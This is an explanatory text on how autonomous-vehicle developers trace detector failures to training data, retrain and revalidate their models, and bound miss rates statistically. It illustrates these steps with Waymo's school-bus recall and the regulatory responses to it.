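1. search the fleet's recordings and the training set for similar signs, and list every label that annotators made under the same guideline version;
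2. revise the guideline, and any dataset requirement that let the defect through;
3. relabel the listed boxes and collect the missing images;
4. retrain the detector;
5. test it on half-hidden signs in heavy rain and on every other slice that the old detector passed;
6. revise the safety case;
7. release the new version to a few vehicles first and watch for further misses.

The engineers can combine map positions of stop signs with weather records to find drives that passed a sign in heavy rain. They shouldn't rely on the faulty detector for this search, because it may have missed the signs they need.

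The engineers revise the labelling guideline before relabelling because annotators who follow the old one will repeat the old mistakes. If the engineers correct 300 boxes but leave DR3 as it is, a supplier can deliver oversized boxes next month and still pass. They could close the gaps in DR3 by limiting the size of boxes and requiring one for every sign, and DR5 could require a minimum number of real heavy-rain images.

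### The data flywheel

Companies with large fleets repeat much of this work continuously. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop of flagging mistakes, relabelling, retraining and redeploying the "data flywheel". They report that by early 2026 Tesla's pipeline had taken in data from over 9 billion miles of supervised driving. Waymo uses a "critic" model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles, and feeds the flagged cases into a simulator for further training.

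Abbaspour and colleagues expect this loop to improve the model and the dataset progressively, but that depends on which mistakes it catches. If a vehicle misses a stop sign and no other sensor, map or person contradicts it, nothing flags the miss. A fleet that records a case whenever a human driver brakes unexpectedly will record many cases in which the software detected a pedestrian late, but few in which both the software and the driver missed a stop sign.

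Each turn of the flywheel also produces a new model, while much of the evidence in the safety case concerns the old one.

### Why retraining can undo verified behaviour

An engineer can often work out which functions a code fix will affect, but retraining can change how a detector handles any image, because images of every kind adjust the same parameters. A training step that raises the scores of half-hidden signs in rain may lower those of clear signs at night. Training the old detector further on only the new images is quicker than starting again with all the data, but it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier.

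Suppose the engineers run the old and new detectors on the same 1,000 test signs, with these invented results:

| Test signs | Old detector misses | New detector misses | Only the old one finds | Only the new one finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| The 200 clear signs at night | 2 | 14 | 12 | 0 |

The overall detection rate rises from 95 to 96 percent, but the miss rate on clear signs at night rises from 1 to 7 percent, so a team that looked only at the overall rate would release a detector that had become worse at night. The evidence for the overall gain is also weaker than the evidence for the loss at night. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15 percent of the time, and a split of 12 to 0 about once in 2,000 comparisons.

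This is visible in the night slice because the slice is large. With 20 signs, the same increase would mean about one extra miss, which nobody would notice. Finding no significant change in a small slice is therefore poor evidence that nothing has changed. Engineers should decide beforehand how much deterioration they would accept in each slice, and collect enough signs to detect any deterioration beyond that limit.

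Engineers also need to recheck the parts of the system they tuned to the old detector. A retrained detector may give systematically higher or lower scores, which would change the rate of false alarms at a confidence threshold like SMIRK's. An anomaly detector trained on the old dataset might reject images that the new detector handles well. The final test therefore has to cover the whole chain with its new settings.

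### What the failure refutes

An incident can undermine a safety case in different places, and each calls for a different revision. The table uses the stop-sign detector.

| Part of the argument | Example | What engineers discover | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle misses at most 5 percent of half-hidden signs in heavy rain | It misses far more | Repair the detector and support the claim with new evidence, or exclude heavy rain from the ODD |
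| Assumption | The recording camera is close enough to the vehicle's | Rain blurs the vehicle's images more | Correct the assumption and recheck everything that relies on it |
| Evidence | A test report gives a detection rate of 97.3 percent | Annotators left most half-hidden signs out of the test labels | Withdraw the report, correct the labels and repeat the test |
| Inference | The dataset meets DR1 to DR5, so it is adequate for heavy rain | Nearly all its heavy-rain images are synthetic, and the detector fails in real rain | Require real images, and look for the same reasoning elsewhere |

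A faulty inference is the easiest of these to overlook, because every statement in the argument may still be true. The dataset meets its five requirements, but meeting them does not show that it is adequate. The developer may have made the same inference for give-way signs and traffic lights, which had no part in the incident.

A single miss doesn't refute a claim that allows some misses. If the claim allows the vehicle to miss 5 percent of half-hidden signs, one miss is unsurprising, but three misses in ten independent encounters would be hard to reconcile with it, since a vehicle that met the limit would miss three or more only about 1 percent of the time. One miss can still reveal a false assumption or a faulty test report, so engineers have reason to investigate it even when it doesn't refute the claim.

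Excluding heavy rain from the ODD is legitimate only if the vehicle can recognise heavy rain and safely stop driving itself. The safety case then needs a new claim that the vehicle can do this, supported by its own evidence.

### Safety performance indicators

Developers can decide in advance which observations would count against a claim. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators (SPIs) for this purpose. As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), an SPI compares a measured value with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. If the value violates the threshold, the claim is false. The claim can also be false when the value stays within the threshold, because an indicator doesn't catch every violation.

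For the stop-sign detector, a lagging indicator could count the signs that vehicles drive past without stopping. A leading indicator, which gives a warning before that happens, could measure how often a vehicle first detects a sign at less than 50 metres, although SR1 specifies detection from 80 metres. Lagging indicators alone don't satisfy UL 4600.

Two of the standard's provisions are particularly useful after retraining. Developers must link SPI data to the version of the item that produced it, and they must consider whether a software update requires new indicators. Without the version link, a month of good results from the old detector could hide a week of bad results from the new one.

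Ratiu and colleagues argue that SPIs keep a safety case valid. In their argument, the developer performs a root cause analysis for every SPI violation, and the response may include revising the safety case, restricting operation, and changing the software or its training data. They also list objections, including that developers may not identify the cause quickly or precisely enough. This objection is serious for data defects because separating them can take many training runs. But a company can lower the speed limit in rain or keep its vehicles out of an area while the analysis continues, since neither step requires knowing the root cause.

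They also propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. If a vehicle runs a stop sign and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set of indicators has a gap that repairing the detector won't close.

A developer may also want to know how far a violation should reduce confidence in a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, work this out for a detector of construction cones in a simulator. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Their method divides confidence in the performance claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

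belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

Here r is the number of successes and s is the number of failures, and the resulting belief is 0.9558. If the vehicle then misses one more cone and engineers just add it to the count, belief falls only to 0.9554, so a large test set can hide the first failures on the road. Herd and colleagues therefore penalise a violation immediately, by moving belief to disbelief, and let confidence grow gradually while there are no violations.

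This makes the safety case respond faster, but the result is no longer an ordinary statistical estimate, as they acknowledge. Their indicator also compares the detector's boxes with the true positions of the cones, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road. A real vehicle can identify some of its misses in hindsight. If it detects a stop sign at 20 metres, software can go back through the earlier frames and count those in which it missed the sign. If it never detects the sign, the misses can't be counted this way unless a map or another vehicle recorded the sign.

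Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same period. The August 2024 draft has separate subclauses on the periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument (14.5), field data collection (14.7) and the evaluation of risk in the field (14.8.1). Subclause 14.8.3 covers "re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". A flywheel that goes straight from retraining to deployment skips re-validation and re-approval.

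### How many encounters a repair needs

After the release, the engineers will want to know whether the absence of further misses means anything. Suppose the new version misses a certain kind of sign with probability p in each encounter, and encounters are independent. The probability of no miss in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

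(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To support a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, the engineers need about 3,000 encounters without a miss. If they plan from the start to tolerate one miss, they need about 4,700. For a weaker bound of 5 percent, 59 encounters without a miss are enough.

A short period without failures is weak evidence that a repair worked. If the repair had no effect and the vehicle still missed one such sign in 1,000, it would have about a 61 percent chance of detecting 500 in a row.

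An encounter here means one approach to one sign, however many frames the camera records. Even separate approaches may not be independent. If a fleet passes the same 30 signs 100 times each, a persistent weakness will show up at the same signs every time. The evidence may then be worth little more than 30 encounters, which give a bound of about 10 percent.

The bound also assumes that monitoring catches every miss. If it catches only half, the engineers need about 6,000 encounters with no recorded miss.

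These numbers are hard to reach for rare conditions. If one stop sign in 1,000 on the fleet's routes is both half hidden and in heavy rain, as in the earlier example, the fleet has to pass about three million signs to collect 3,000 encounters. With 200 vehicles that each pass 50 stop signs a day, this takes 300 days. Strictly, the count restarts whenever the company retrains the detector, so if it releases a new version every month, no version would complete the count.

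Engineers can carry evidence over from one version to the next, but they must justify the assumption that the changes did not affect the relevant behaviour. They can also stage encounters on a test track, with sprinklers and branches. Three hundred successful approaches would give a bound of 1 percent for signs and rain like those on the track. Applying that bound to the road requires a further inference.

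### Testing on the failure's own data

An obvious way to test a repair is to run the new detector on the recording of the original failure. If the detector misses the sign again, the repair hasn't worked for that case, but finding the sign is much weaker evidence that the repair succeeded.

In the invented example, 40 percent of detectors retrained on the unrepaired data also found the sign. The engineers had picked this image because the deployed detector failed on it, so some apparent improvement was likely after any retraining. If they added the image to the training set, the new detector may have memorised it. Leaving out only that frame doesn't help much, because the neighbouring frames are near-copies.

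Choosing among repairs by testing them repeatedly on the same images can understate the miss rate, even if none of those images was in the training set. Suppose the engineers try ten versions of a repair, all of which really miss 10 percent of half-hidden signs, and test each on the same 50 signs. If the results are independent, there is a 69 percent chance that at least one version misses no more than two signs, for a measured rate of 4 percent or less. If the engineers release that version and report its measured rate, the safety case will understate the true miss rate by more than half.

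The engineers should divide the new recordings by location before any retraining. They can use some locations for training, others to choose between versions, and a last group only once, to test the version they intend to release. They should keep the original recording as a regression test, because a later version that fails on it again has clearly regressed, but they shouldn't count it among the 3,000 encounters.

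### Waymo's school-bus recall

A Waymo recall shows how hard it is to judge a repair from outside the company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December 2025, covers 3,067 vehicles. Some had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, and then drove on too early.

According to the filing, the software already had features to keep the vehicle from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release on 20 August changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, it sometimes classified the vehicle as being in a school bus's way and needing to move. This was a regression, in which an existing feature became unsafe because another part of the software had changed.

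In its filing, Waymo describes a wrong prediction and a wrong priority, not a failure to detect the bus. It left the cause field blank and didn't mention training data, so nothing in the filing supports attributing the behaviour to a data defect.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo installed a fix in all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. A week later, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district in Texas had documented. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka asked whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up and drop-off times,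 as the district had requested.

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total for the school year to 24.

The last of these had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, states that the Waymo vehicle stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Retraining a detector would not have corrected that answer, though better recognition might have made the query unnecessary. In a safety case, the event would primarily be evidence against any assumption that remote assistants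 answer such queries correctly. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Data collection in Austin

Waymo collected data with the school district. The district's transport director told School Transportation News, for *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, that in early December he provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. He described it as a test of the software and said that two or three more violations followed. In a statement to FOX 7 Austin, Waymo called it "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" and said it was reviewing what it had learned.

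Neither account establishes that Waymo trained a model on the recordings. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, writes that the company created additional training data, but the statement he quotes mentions only data collection. Recordings of different light patterns could be used for training, testing or both. There would be too few of them to prove that a repair had worked. Even if each car had approached a bus every five minutes, the session would have produced 96 encounters, all in one parking lot. If none had failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 3 percent.

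### The query into the remedy

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency keeps the totals confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

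The incidents show that the remedy did not stop Waymo's vehicles from passing school buses, but they don't show that it had no effect. The August release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came nearly a year after the fix. If there were 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second, most would have happened after the fix, but the daily rate would have fallen by about 73 percent. A fair comparison also has to allow for school holidays and changes in fleet size, so it needs the number of encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA had asked for that number for each vehicle in December 2025.

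Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but nobody can put an upper bound on the violation rate without knowing the number of encounters. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. Every Austin school bus has cameras, so the district would probably notice most violations there, but other cities may not.

Koopman, who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, argues that the repeated failures mean Waymo's safety argument has collapsed. He would exclude stopped school buses from the ODD until Waymo can prove it has solved the problem. He also objects to relying on Waymo's 100 million miles of experience, because Waymo drove most of them with other software versions. Waymo points out that its vehicles have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do.

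Both can be right because they address different claims. A low overall injury rate supports a claim about average safety, but it can't support the claim that vehicles stay stopped for school buses when videos show otherwise. Koopman's comparison with human drivers is weaker. He compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars with a violation rate of roughly 1 percent among Austin's drivers, but a robotaxi is on the road for much of the day and probably meets many more buses than a private car does.

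His case on the ODD is strong. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during certain morning and afternoon hours, and Waymo declined. In 2026 Waymo did restrict its operations after other failures. It limited freeway driving until it could find the root causes of the construction-zone incidents and, according to NHTSA, tightened its weather limits as an interim remedy after vehicles drove into standing water.

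### What the law requires after an incident

US rules require companies to report and explain certain failures, but the documents in the school-bus case contain no explicit questions about training data. NHTSA's standing order on crashes required Waymo to report its 23 January 2026 collision with a child in Santa Monica, and NHTSA received the report five days later. The order may not cover passing a school bus without a collision, so the agency used a different power in the school-bus case.

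NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to identify the causal and contributing factors of each incident and the failure mechanisms behind the behaviour. Waymo also had to describe how it detects and classifies stopped school buses and list every relevant design change since March 2020. A company that doesn't respond fully and on time risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

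The request defines the system under investigation as including "software, hardware, data", on or off the vehicle. A change to a training dataset could therefore count as a design change that Waymo had to disclose. But the letter contains no question about which data a model learned from, and a company could name a wrong prediction as the causal factor without tracing it further.

Rules elsewhere also focus on incidents and risks. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field and report critical ones to the approval authority. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to report safety-relevant occurrences in service. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents in order to reduce future risks rather than assign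 blame. None of the three, as first adopted, contained a general duty to trace an incident to training data.

ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by requiring companies to analyse and revise datasets. But it is voluntary and binds a company only if a contract, a regulator or the company's own safety case adopts it.
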